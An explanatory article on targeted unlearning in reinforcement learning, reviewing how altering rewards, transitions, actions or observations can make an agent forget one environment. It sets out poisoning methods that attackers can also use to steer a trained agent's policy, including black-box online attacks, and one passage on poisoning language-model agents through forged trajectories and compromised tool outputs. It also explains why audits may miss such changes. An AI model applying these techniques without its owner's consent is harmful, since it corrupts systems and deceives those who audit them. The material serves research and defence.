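# Targeted unlearning in reinforcement learning through training-data manipulation

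## How an agent learns from experience, and what it means for it to forget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards the actions that were rewarded. Because the agent learns from experience, changing that experience can change what it is able to do. In targeted unlearning, the agent's owner changes its experience to remove what it learned from one environment, one set of records or one person's data while preserving its other abilities. Attackers can also manipulate an agent's experience to introduce failures.

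*Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple case in which an agent trained on twenty grid worlds has to forget one and keep the other nineteen. Each grid world is a small map of squares with obstacles and a destination. The grid worlds stand in for places whose owners may withdraw permission, such as a home that a household robot has learned or a street map that includes restricted sites. What it means to forget a grid world depends on how the agent learned it.

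### One step of learning

The agent's state is its situation at a given moment. In a grid world, this is roughly where the agent is and what surrounds it. The agent takes an action, here a move up, down, left or right, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a next state. The transition function determines the next state, or its probabilities, for each state and action, so it differs between grid worlds with obstacles in different places. One recorded experience, also called a transition, consists of a state, action, reward and next state. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

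The agent aims for a high return, the sum of all rewards along a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward i steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power i, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with good Q-values can act well simply by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

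Q-learning, the method behind most of the grid-world experiments, improves these estimates one record at a time:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the gap between the action's value estimated from the record and the current estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the update closes.

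Suppose that on a certain square the agent values "right" at 4.0 and "up" at 3.0. It goes right, pays a step cost of −1, and lands on a square whose best action has a Q-value of 8.0. With γ = 0.9, this record gives "right" a value of −1 + 0.9 × 8.0 = 6.2. The gap from the current estimate is 2.2, so with α = 0.5 the estimate rises to 5.1. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the list of Q-values, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the average squared gap over a batch of records. The logic is the same, except that one weight adjustment can change the values of many states at once.

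### Online learning, offline learning and the replay buffer

An agent that learns online collects its training data by acting. It tries something, updates its policy, and uses the new policy to decide what to try next. Learning this way is often too dangerous. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that wants an agent to recommend treatments but cannot let a half-trained one experiment on patients. The hospital can instead train the agent offline, on a fixed set of trajectories collected beforehand, so that the agent does not act in a real environment until it is deployed.

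Many online agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw training batches. A record in the buffer can therefore shape the policy long after the step that produced it. Altering the buffer is a separate intervention from altering what happens in the environment.

Whether training is online or offline matters to anyone who wants to change what the agent learns. Offline, they can inspect the whole data set before training starts. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) points out that in online training the future records do not exist yet, and each change to the present ones alters which records come next. Judging a change by its immediate effect can be badly misleading. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which an attacker lures the agent into the less rewarding of two first moves, but that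 move leads to a much larger reward.

### What can change in a record, and who can change it

Poisoning means changing training experience, rewards or environments so that the agent learns something different from what it otherwise would. It differs from an evasion attack, which uses crafted inputs to mislead a trained policy without changing it. Poisoning can target any part of the grid-world step above. The table shows one change at a time to that step, using the same invented numbers.

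| Change to the record | Effect of the update | Preferred move afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Right" rises from 4.0 to 5.1 | Right |
| Reward of −10 in place of −1 | "Right" falls to 0.6 | Up |
| Next state replaced by a dead end whose best Q-value is 0 | "Right" falls to 1.5 | Up |
| Action relabelled "up" | "Up" rises from 3.0 to 4.6 | Up |
| Observed state replaced by another square | The other square's value moves; "right" stays at 4.0 | Right |
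| Record left out | "Right" stays at 4.0 | Right |

Leaving a record out is the mildest of these changes, since it only keeps the agent from learning from that record. The false reward has a larger effect. Repeating the step once with the true reward would raise the value of "right" back to 3.4, just above "up", but an agent that learns online may not repeat the step for a long time, because it now goes up.

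In Sun and colleagues' recommender-system example, the user is the state, the recommended item is the action, and the click is the reward. Someone can fake or block a click, raise a teenager's recorded age, or add an item to the list of recommendations. Sun and colleagues also distinguish changes to the records from changes to the environment itself, as when a seller alters prices and customers behave differently in response. They consider the second kind more powerful and harder to defend against. This seems right, because the records would accurately describe the altered environment, and checking them for internal consistency would reveal nothing wrong.

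Relabelling an action in the buffer has the same effect as changing the action before it reaches the environment. If the agent chooses "up" but something pushes it right, it stores the results of going right under "up", as in the fourth row of the table. Relabelling is easier to detect because the agent can compare the stored action with the one it chose, a check that doesn't reveal a push from outside.

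The agent's owner can usually access the environments, the reward function, the buffer and the training code. Ye and colleagues assume an owner who either can send the agent back into the target environment to collect new records or has kept the old ones labelled by environment. The person who requests the removal often has far less access. In Ye and colleagues' setting, the owner of a home or a map can demand that the agent forget it but cannot access the records the agent made.

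A data contributor controls whole trajectories and chooses which ones to supply. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes an attacker who poses as a data provider and supplies trajectories for training. It also describes an attacker who compromises a web page or a software tool's output without ever touching the data set. Another agent produces faulty demonstrations from this material, and the developer trains on them.

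Whoever supplies the environment is well placed to interfere with training, though in a narrower way. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the attacker publishes a simulator that works properly except that it sometimes executes a different action from the one the agent chose. This changes only the next state, and the attacker needs no control over rewards. The paper contrasts this interference during the interaction with earlier attacks that make the much stronger assumption that the attacker can access the replay buffer directly.

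An attacker can also intercept and change what passes between the agent and its environment. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker changes the reward and next state that reach the agent, but not the environment's transition function, and does not need to know which learning algorithm the agent runs. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the attacker change only the agent's actions. It describes this attack as more restricted, because changing an action affects what the agent observes less directly and a small set of actions leaves few options.

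### Three meanings of "forgotten"

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces this interest to the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which researchers often read as covering trained models as well as stored data, though lawyers still dispute that reading. Deleting a row from a database does not change a model already trained on it, and training a new model for every request takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore look for methods that need less, but they disagree on what those methods should achieve.

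Ye and colleagues equate forgetting an environment with "performing deterioratively in that environment". Formally, they look for a new policy that minimizes the largest Q-value in that environment's states while keeping Q-values elsewhere as close as possible to the old ones. They defend this definition with the common-sense observation that people who have forgotten a place find things in it more slowly than people who know it.

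A second meaning of forgetting compares the agent with one that never had the data. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) illustrates exact unlearning with a shop's recommender system. After a customer asks for deletion, the system must be statistically indistinguishable from one in which a fixed dummy customer had taken her place from the start. Approximate unlearning only requires the result to be close to that of retraining, so that a chosen measure of distance between the two distributions of possible models, or of their behaviour, stays below a set tolerance. In both cases, the agent's score in the target context is relevant only as part of the comparison with retraining.

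The definition also concerns the procedure more than any single finished agent, which makes auditing difficult. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, cite a theoretical result that training on two data sets with nothing in common can yield almost identical weights. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the weights alone whether the data was used in training.

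The third meaning of forgetting is that an observer can't find out what the agent was trained on. A trained policy reveals a lot about its training environment. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) describes a search procedure that recovers a grid world's transition map from the policy, given some constraints on the map. The standard tool for single records is membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Whether such attempts fail depends on what the observer has. An observer with access only to the new agent may learn nothing, but one who also kept a copy of the old agent can compare the two.

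In the twenty grid worlds, an agent can forget a world in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the owner deletes one world and retrains from scratch on the other nineteen. The agent has then forgotten the deleted world in the second sense, but not in the first. Ye and colleagues tried this, and the retrained agent did almost as well in the deleted world as before, because it could learn to avoid obstacles and head for the destination equally well from the other nineteen. Now suppose the owner instead trains the agent to fail in the target world. This meets the first meaning but not the second, since an agent that had never seen the world would have coped. It may not meet the third either. Kurmanji and colleagues note that conspicuously poor performance on an example can reveal that somebody had it unlearned, so an agent that does well in nineteen worlds and badly in the twentieth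 can reveal which one its owner wanted hidden.

Training an agent to fail carries a further risk. An agent that always takes the worst available move still retains what it learned about the environment, and an observer who suspects this can recover that knowledge by reversing its choices. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that their methods leave enough randomness in the agent's choices to obscure what it learned. They also report that a reconstruction attack recovered less of the target environment after unlearning than before. The protection therefore comes from the randomness, not from the agent's low score.

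The analogy with a forgotten place is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that unfamiliarity produces poor performance. A retrained agent that generalises well can still perform well in a place it has never seen. Ye and colleagues instead reject retraining as the standard, arguing that reinforcement learning is a different kind of learning. Their position is defensible when the owner wants to remove a capability, but harder to defend when the aim is privacy, which is the reason they mostly give.

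Retraining also has limits. Bogen and colleagues stress that removing data guarantees nothing about what a model will produce afterwards, because it may reach the same output by generalising from the remaining data. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) shows for image and other classifiers that comparing the models before and after deletion can expose the deleted record, even when the owner retrained from scratch. Deletion may also expose people who did not request it. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) construct tasks in which an attacker who controls very few data points reconstructs almost the entire data set just by having points deleted from a system that imitates perfect retraining.

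Researchers use the word "unlearning" loosely. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), writing about language models in *Position*, want to reserve it for the comparison with retraining and call the other meanings suppression, editing or alignment. By their definition, an agent trained to fail in one world has not unlearned it. Yet *UBA-ORL* (2026) classifies the work of both Ye and colleagues and Gong and colleagues as approximate unlearning. Gong and colleagues use all three meanings. They define the goal as an agent that behaves as if it had trained without the chosen trajectories, pursue it by making the agent perform worse in the states those trajectories contain, and test it by checking whether an auditor can still tell that the trajectories were in the training data.

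The distinction matters in practice because it is easy to make an agent score badly without removing much of what it learned. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that, with most of them, the supposedly forgotten information could largely be restored from the network's intermediate layers. A policy network may behave differently from a classifier, but an auditor who has measured only a low return in the target context cannot yet conclude that the agent has forgotten what it learned there.

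### Targeted removal, general damage and attack

An agent that performs badly everywhere would also earn a low return in the target context, so an owner has to measure performance in the retained context too. The degradation is targeted only if that performance holds up. The crudest method is to flip the sign of every reward in the target world, so that the agent is penalised for reaching the destination. Ye and colleagues advise against this because the agent relies on one reward structure across all its worlds, and the inversion can disrupt its behaviour in the others. Such damage to the retained context is called over-unlearning.

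The literature on attacks uses the word "targeted" differently. For Sun and colleagues, a targeted attack steers the agent towards a policy chosen in advance, while a non-targeted attack lowers its total reward. They consider non-targeted attacks usually harder for an attacker who does not know the environment, since the attacker must first work out which behaviour is worst. A failure confined to one context is targeted in both senses, because the chosen policy is the same as the old one everywhere else.

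Such an attack can be mechanically identical to unlearning. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an attacker alters rewards and transitions so that the agent adopts a policy the attacker chose. In one of the two methods of Ye and colleagues, which they also call poisoning, the owner does much the same to the target world, moving obstacles and letting the agent relearn there until its old route no longer works. The two cases differ in consent and purpose. The agent's owner runs the removal, normally because someone with a claim to the data asked for it, whereas an attacker acts without the owner's agreement and wants the failure for its own use. Neither difference is visible in the altered records, so an auditor who finds new obstacles in a grid world needs to see the request that led to the change and who approved it.

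## Choosing which part of the experience to change

An owner with an approved removal request must decide which records to alter and by how much. Most of the theory behind this choice comes from research on attackers, who want to change as little as possible to avoid detection. An owner doesn't need secrecy but can use the same calculations, because a smaller change leaves more of the agent's experience accurate.

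### The smallest change that works

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies an offline agent that estimates its environment from a batch of records. The agent averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, counts how often each next state followed, and computes the best policy for the estimated environment. The attacker knows this procedure and can alter only the rewards in the batch.

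The calculation starts from a desired policy d, which names one action for every state. For targeted unlearning, d(s) is a new action in the target states and the agent's old action everywhere else. Ma and colleagues set up their grid-world experiments in this way. The task is to find altered rewards r′ that minimise the distance between r′ and the recorded rewards r, subject to two conditions:

Q(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Q(s′, d(s′)), for every state s and action a

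Q(s, d(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every state s and every action a other than d(s)

R′(s, a) is the average altered reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the estimated probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all next states. The first condition gives the Q-values under d. The second requires the desired action's Q-value to exceed every other action's by a margin ε, which rules out ties. The distance can be Euclidean (the square root of the summed squares of the changes), the sum of the absolute changes, or the largest single change.

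The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution overall, rather than one that is only better than nearby solutions. Q-values normally involve a maximum over actions in the next state s′, which would make the problem non-convex. But the margin guarantees that d(s′) is the best action in s′, so its value can replace the maximum, and both conditions become linear.

Ma and colleagues also prove that the problem always has a solution, whatever the desired policy. Their proof gives every desired action a Q-value of ε and every other action a Q-value of 0. Rewards of (1 − γ)ε for the desired actions and −γε for the others produce exactly these values. Replacing the original rewards with these erases all the information they carried about the task, so the minimisation is still needed to find a solution that loses less of it.

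The owner can estimate how much the data must change before solving for the changes. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the desired action's value falls short of the best alternative's in the original data, plus the margin. Ma and colleagues show that if the owner minimizes the largest single change, that change lies between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ. With γ = 0.9, the range is 0.05Δ to 0.95Δ, which is wide but enough to compare one desired policy with another.

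### A worked example

Suppose that in state T the action "right" ends the episode with a reward of 1.0 and "left" ends it with 0.2. The owner wants the reward for "left" to be 0.1 higher than the reward for "right", so the difference between them has to change by 0.9. Splitting the change equally lowers "right" to 0.55 and raises "left" to 0.65, a Euclidean change of √(0.45² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.64. Raising "left" alone to 1.1 is a change of 0.9.

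The retained context also contains an earlier state, U. From U, the agent can either move to T, with no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, or end the episode elsewhere with a reward of 0.7. Before any change, moving to T is worth 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, so the agent moves to T. The table shows how different changes affect that choice, assuming one record for each action. The last column uses the true rewards because the agent collects those once deployed.

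| Change | "Right" and "left" in T | Cost | Learned value of moving to T | Choice in U | True return from U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | Move to T | 0.9 |
| Split between both actions | 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.585 | Elsewhere | 0.7 |
| Raise "left" alone | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Move to T | 0.18 |
| Lower "right" alone | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | Elsewhere | 0.7 |
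| Alter rewards in U as well | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 | Move to T | 0.18 |

The split requires the smallest change to alter the choice in T, but it also reverses the choice in U. Raising "left" keeps the agent moving from U to T, where it now goes left and collects 0.2, worth 0.18 from U. An auditor who compared the agent's actions in U before and after would find no difference, but comparing returns would reveal an 80% drop.

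The last row gives the full solution when the agent must also keep its old choice in U by a margin of 0.1. It adds 0.09 to the reward for moving to T and cuts the reward elsewhere from 0.7 to 0.61. Keeping the old behaviour takes almost no extra change to the rewards, but it requires false rewards in a state that the owner meant to leave alone. The true return is still 0.18.

Preserving behaviour and preserving return are therefore different constraints, and an owner has to choose between them when a retained state leads into the target context. Once the desired policy is fixed, its true return depends only on that policy and the real environment, not on the altered rewards, so the owner can estimate it from the original data before changing any records. If return matters more, the desired policy should send the agent from U to the other exit, which yields 0.7. Keeping the old action in U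 would then be a form of over-unlearning, even though the agent's behaviour there hadn't changed.

The number of records matters too. An agent that knows T well has probably gone right far more often than left. If the batch holds 100 records of "right" and one of "left", shifting the average for "right" means altering 100 records, while shifting the average for "left" means altering only one. The smallest edit that changes the choice in T therefore leaves "right" at 0.99 and raises "left" to 1.09. The estimated value of moving to T is then 0.98, so the agent keeps its choice in U, and the true return of that choice collapses. The same rule changed the choice in U when the data were balanced, and the only difference here is how often the agent tried each action.

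### Size and location are poor guides to effect

In one of Ma and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent can take a short route through squares that each lose it 10 points or a longer route that avoids them. They made the agent prefer the short route with reward changes of Euclidean size 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. When they minimised the sum of absolute changes instead, the solution altered a single reward, adding 3.27 to the action "up" at the destination. The agent could repeat that action forever after arriving, so arriving sooner now earned more overall, even through the penalised squares. An audit of only the records along the new route would have missed this change.

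Large changes can also have no effect on the policy. Ma and colleagues built an environment with two states in which staying put earned 1 and moving earned 0. Swapping the rewards made the agent move. They compared this with reward shaping, a technique that adjusts rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Shaping cut all four rewards by 1, and the agent still stayed put, even though this change and the swap both had a Euclidean size of 2. An auditor therefore needs to recompute the policy from the altered data, because the amount of alteration doesn't determine what the agent will learn.

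### When no solution exists

Rewards are easy to work with because they enter Q-values directly and can usually be set to any value. Limiting the changes can make the problem unsolvable. If no reward in T may change by more than 0.4, "left" can rise only to 0.6 and "right" can fall only to 0.6, so "left" can at most tie with "right". *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that bounds on rewards can make attacks that alter them impossible.

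Some agents can't learn every policy. Ma and colleagues also tested a linear quadratic regulator, a controller whose action is always a linear function of the state. It can learn a desired policy only if that policy is optimal for some quadratic loss. Within that limit, they redirected a simulated vehicle to a different destination by altering only 10 of 400 rewards.

Changing transitions is harder. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that maximise average reward over an endless task. Altering a transition changes both how often the agent visits each state and what each action leads to. These two effects multiply, so the problem is no longer convex in general. It may also have no solution, because if every state gives nearly the same reward, changing where the agent goes barely affects its average reward.

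Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for transition changes to succeed. Roughly, it holds if the desired action either gives enough extra immediate reward or leads to a good enough future to make up for a smaller immediate reward. The attacker can then make the other actions worse by making them lead more often to the least valuable state. In their four-state simulation, reward changes worked at every margin they tried, up to 1, while transition changes became impossible above 0.85.

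Rakhsha and colleagues make the problem convex again by leaving the transitions of the desired actions unchanged. The problem then splits into one small problem for each undesired action in each state. With 100 states, their solver took about 157 seconds on the general transition problem and 1.2 seconds on the restricted one. However, the restricted solution can require much larger changes to the transitions, because it can't improve the desired actions.

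In the worked example, a transition change could make "left" return the agent to T instead of ending the episode, so that the agent could collect 0.2 again. This would have to happen at least 91% of the time for "left" to be worth 1.1. It would also make T look worth 0.99 from U, the same inflated value that raising the reward for "left" would produce.

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* extends this work to discounted rewards and to attackers who change rewards and transitions together. Suppose that the attacker incurs a penalty of C_r per unit of reward change and C_p per unit of probability change. Lowering a reward by x lowers the Q-value by x, for a penalty of x × C_r. Shifting probability p from a good next state to the worst one lowers the Q-value by γ × p × (V_good − V_worst), where V is the value of a state. The penalty is 2p × C_p, because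 one probability falls and another rises. Changing transitions lowers the Q-value more for the same penalty when γ × C_r × (V_good − V_worst) is greater than 2 × C_p. With γ = 0.9 and C_r = C_p, the two states must differ in value by more than 2.2. The mathematics doesn't determine C_r and C_p, so the owner has to judge how heavily to penalise a moved wall relative to a false reward.

Mohammadi and colleagues consider someone who cannot change rewards or transitions directly but controls another agent in the same environment. They prove that deciding whether any behaviour of that agent can force the desired policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The reward problem is easy largely because the rewards can be changed directly.

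### Learning while the change is under way

The owner of an offline dataset makes each change once. With an online agent, somebody has to supply altered feedback throughout training, so the total change depends on how often the agent takes each action. In T, the split changes the reward by 0.45 on every visit, even after the agent has learned to go left. Lowering "right" alone changes the reward by 0.9, but only when the agent goes right, so it requires less change on average once the agent goes right on fewer than half its visits.

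Rakhsha and colleagues prove a general version of this for no-regret learners, whose average shortfall from the best available policy shrinks towards zero. If the attacker leaves the desired actions untouched, the average amount of manipulation per step also shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, manipulation can continue at a steady rate forever. Leaving the desired actions untouched also helps an owner because the agent learns their true consequences, so from U it can recognise that T is now worth only 0.18 and choose the other exit.

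The methods described so far assume that whoever makes the change knows the environment's transition probabilities. An owner with a simulator or a large buffer can often estimate them, but an outside attacker may have to learn them during training. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* replaces the strict margin with a penalty that grows as the attack proceeds, and estimates the effect of each change from the next states the agent reaches.

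Penalising the squared error in the Q-value equation would require two independent next states from the same state and action, but a live environment provides only one. The method avoids this problem by searching over Q-values and calculating which rewards would produce them. With some probability, it also replaces the recorded next state with a random one that could have followed. The attacker therefore has to know which next states are possible, but not how likely they are. Allowing only possible next states would rule out the loop in T, because "left" never leads back to T in the real environment.

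The paper tests its method only in a maze. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an attack that assumes even less, starting with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. The attack targets a sequence of agents. If they are no-regret learners, it provably performs nearly as well as the best attack with full knowledge, so keeping the environment's workings secret is a weak defence.

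### Rewards, transitions, actions or observations

The choice of what to change depends as much on access and detection as on cost.

| What changes | Access needed | Side effects | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward function, the stored rewards or the channel that delivers them | Earlier states that lead to the altered one gain or lose value | Easy to find if a known rule sets the reward; hard if it comes from people's clicks or ratings |
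| Transition | The environment, or the next states in the records | Earlier states gain or lose value, and the agent may gather different experience | A changed environment leaves accurate records; forged next states can break a trajectory or occur at the wrong rate |
| Action | The channel between agent and environment, or the action labels | Actions take on each other's consequences, including where they lead | A comparison of chosen and executed actions exposes it; the training score may not |
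| Observation | The sensors, or the states in the records | The agent credits experience to the wrong state, which may be a retained one | Needs an independent record of where the agent was |

Rewards are usually the simplest part for owners to change, because the optimisation is convex. An outsider may be unable to change them because, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, rewards are often internal to the agent or specific to its goal. Rakhsha and colleagues give inventory management as a case where transitions are more natural to change, because supply and demand determine what happens next and other people can influence both.

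*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* changes the agent's actions, and assumes only that the attacker can hijack the communication between agent and environment. Suppose that in T the attacker executes "left" whenever the agent chooses "right", and "right" whenever it chooses "left". The agent learns that "left" is worth 1.0 and "right" 0.2. It chooses "left" and keeps collecting 1.0 for as long as the swap continues, so its training score looks good. The failure appears only after deployment, when the swap stops and "left" earns 0.2. An owner who used this method would need to test the agent with the interference switched off.

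Changing observations seems the least suitable option for a careful removal. To make "left" look good in T, someone could take a record of a rewarding "left" in another state and relabel it as having happened in T. The other state would lose that record, and if it belongs to the retained context, the agent may stop learning the right action there.

### What changes when states share parameters

These feasibility results mostly concern tabular agents, which store a separate Q-value for every state and action, rather than neural networks, where states share weights. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler form of sharing, a linear model in which a list of numbers called features describes each action in each state. Rewards, transition probabilities and Q-values are all weighted sums of those features.

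Shared features can make a desired policy impossible. Suppose a retained state W has the same features as T for both "left" and "right". The agent's Q-values in W must then equal those in T, so no set of rewards can make it go left in T and right in W. A tabular agent could learn this policy because it stores the two states separately. The target context is therefore hardest to isolate when the agent represents it much like a context it should retain.

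Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for less extreme cases. The test solves a convex problem to find the largest margin by which the desired actions can outperform the others in the states that the desired policy visits, with the rewards for the desired actions unchanged and the size of the reward weights limited. If this margin is positive, an attacker can impose the policy on any no-regret learner with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, the tampering required grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no special defences. They call such environments intrinsically robust.

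A negative result is less conclusive for an owner than for an attacker, because someone editing an offline batch can also edit the data for the desired actions, which the test forbids. A positive result also covers less than an owner might want, because the test excludes retained states that the desired policy never visits.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues applied the test to standard deep-learning environments, which fall outside its assumptions, by learning linear features for them. The environments classified as robust were much harder to poison than the others. The researchers caution that the guarantee applies to the linear representation and may not hold for the original environment.

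A deep network departs further from the theory. Its features shift during training, and training may stop before it reaches the solution that the optimisation assumes. The network may also have no records at all for some actions, whereas Ma and colleagues' tabular results require at least one record of every action in every state. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes scaling full-knowledge attacks to such networks as an open question. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless steered deep agents towards chosen policies on a limited budget without that theory. An owner has a harder job than an attacker, because the owner must do more than steer the agent in the target context. The solution for a tabular agent can suggest which records to alter,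 but the owner still has to train the network on them and measure what happens in states like W.

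## Making a trained agent forget a whole environment

Ye and colleagues keep training a working agent until it fails in one environment, while trying to keep its performance in the others. One method, decremental fine-tuning, directly lowers the agent's Q-values in the target environment. The other, environment poisoning, alters the target environment and retrains the agent there, so that what it learns no longer suits the original. Both methods need access to the target environment one last time before the owner deletes it.

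### Decremental fine-tuning

The owner first has the agent explore the target environment by choosing each action with equal probability. This random walk covers more of the environment than a trained agent would, since a trained agent would head straight for the destination and see few squares on the way. In the grid world, the walk lasts a fixed number of steps. In a simulated aircraft-landing task, it consists of random landings.

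The owner then fine-tunes the agent to reduce this loss:

L = average over target states of ‖Q′(s)‖∞ + average over retained states of ‖Q′(s) − Q(s)‖∞

Q(s) contains the old agent's Q-values in state s, one for each action, and Q′(s) contains the new agent's. As in Ye and colleagues' definition of forgetting, the first term lowers values in the target environment and the second keeps them steady in the other environments. Nobody can compute the second term over every retained state, so Ye and colleagues sample states evenly from the retained environments and use that sample throughout.

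In standard notation, the double bars in ‖·‖∞ mean the largest absolute value in a list. Suppose the four actions in a target state have Q-values of −20, −30, −40 and −50, as they might in a grid world where moves carry penalties. The largest absolute value is 50, which belongs to the worst action. Reducing it means raising −50 towards zero, which keeps the best action in first place until all four values tie, the opposite of what the owner wants. If the bars instead mean the largest signed value, the loss pushes −20 down, and the agent's preference changes once that value falls below −30.

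The second term has to use absolute values, though. If every Q-value in a retained state fell by 100, the largest signed difference would be −100, and the loss would fall despite the damage. An implementation therefore needs the signed maximum in the first term and the largest absolute difference in the second. The problem is easy to miss in tasks with positive returns, because the two readings then agree. In Ye and colleagues' version of the loss for forgetting a single trajectory, the second term has no absolute value, so anyone who implemented it as written could reduce the loss by lowering Q-values everywhere.

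A smaller problem with the signed maximum is that it has no lower bound. The first term, as written, uses the states from the random walk but not the recorded rewards, so it can keep lowering the network's values long after the agent's behaviour has changed. The owner can set a lower bound at the lowest return the environment allows, or stop training once the agent behaves as intended.

### Environment poisoning

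Environment poisoning involves two learners. The agent learns to act in the altered target environment, and a program run by the owner learns which alterations to make. Ye and colleagues treat the owner's side as a reinforcement-learning problem in its own right. Its states are the agent's successive policies, its actions are changes to the target's transitions, and its reward in round i is:

R_i = λ₁ × Δ(π_i, π′) + λ₂ × Σ π_i(s, a) × r(s, a)

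Δ measures how much the agent's updated policy π′ differs from its current policy π_i in the target environment. Ye and colleagues suggest using KL divergence for Δ, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the second term, π_i(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, r(s, a) is the reward for doing so, and the sum runs over all actions in a sample of retained states. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms.

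Each round has four steps:

1. The owner's program chooses an alteration, such as a new obstacle. It usually picks the one with the highest estimated value, but with a probability of 0.1 to 0.2 it tries another at random.
2. The agent trains in the altered target environment and arrives at a new policy.
3. The program computes R_i.
4. It uses R_i, together with the old policy, the alteration and the new policy, to improve its next choice.

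The next round alters the environment further. After a fixed number of rounds, the owner keeps the last policy.

R_i does not measure whether the agent fails in the real target environment. Δ is large whenever the policy changes a lot, even if the agent only switches between two equally good routes. The second term is a weak check on the retained environments because it adds up immediate rewards and ignores the later effects of each action. In a grid world where most moves earn the same reward, an agent could take long detours without lowering this term much. Step 2 does not use the retained environments, so they affect the agent only through the choice of alterations. A careful owner would test each round's policy in the unaltered target and in every retained environment, and keep the best policy instead of the last.

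Ye and colleagues also varied the poisoning level, their term for the number of components that differ between the true next state and the one shown to the agent. A grid-world state in these tests has eight components, and the usual level was 3. Higher levels produced stronger forgetting. But when the owner changes more components, the altered state is more likely to be one that the real environment could not produce, and it is easier to recognise as false.

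### What happened in the experiments

Besides the grid world, the tests covered aircraft landing, film recommendation, a simulated household called Virtual Home, and Maze Explorer, where the agent collects keys in a three-dimensional maze. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network. The results are averages over 100 repetitions. The table shows four of the tests, and its last column averages the scores Ye and colleagues list for each retained environment.

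| Task and method | Steps in target | Reward in target | Average reward in retained environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, decremental | 19.34 to 55.8 | −44 to −273.5 | −51.8 to −62.3 |
| Aircraft landing, decremental | 10.72 to 36.9 | 50 to −115 | 49.4 to 41.5 |
| Virtual Home, poisoning | 26.34 to 55.6 | 92.88 to 6.48 | 87.3 to 84.0 |
| Maze Explorer, poisoning | 35.2 to 77.3 | 88 to 21.2 | 86.3 to 84.0 |

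The target scores collapsed in every case. The rows don't show how the methods rank, because each task appears with only one of them, but poisoning gave a similar overall pattern in the grid world.

Ye and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour in the forgotten grid world as randomised, but the step counts make this uncertain. The worlds are 10 squares by 10, so a route of about 19 steps runs nearly from corner to corner. An agent moving purely at random on an empty grid would need more than 500 steps on average to cover that distance. At 55.8 steps, the agent either still tended to move towards the goal or reached a limit on episode length. An auditor would need to know that limit before calling the behaviour random.

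The film recommender is the closest example to an ordinary privacy request. Each user is treated as an environment, and the agent decides whether to recommend a film. Accuracy for the removed user fell from 92.07% to 68.63% with decremental fine-tuning and to 64.41% with poisoning. For the other users, it fell from 91.52% to 90.89% and 91.43%, respectively. Both results for the removed user are above the 50% expected from random choices between two options, although Ye and colleagues conclude that the recommender now makes random recommendations to that user. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from tastes this user shares with others. A comparison with a recommender trained without this user would show how much, but the paper doesn't report one.

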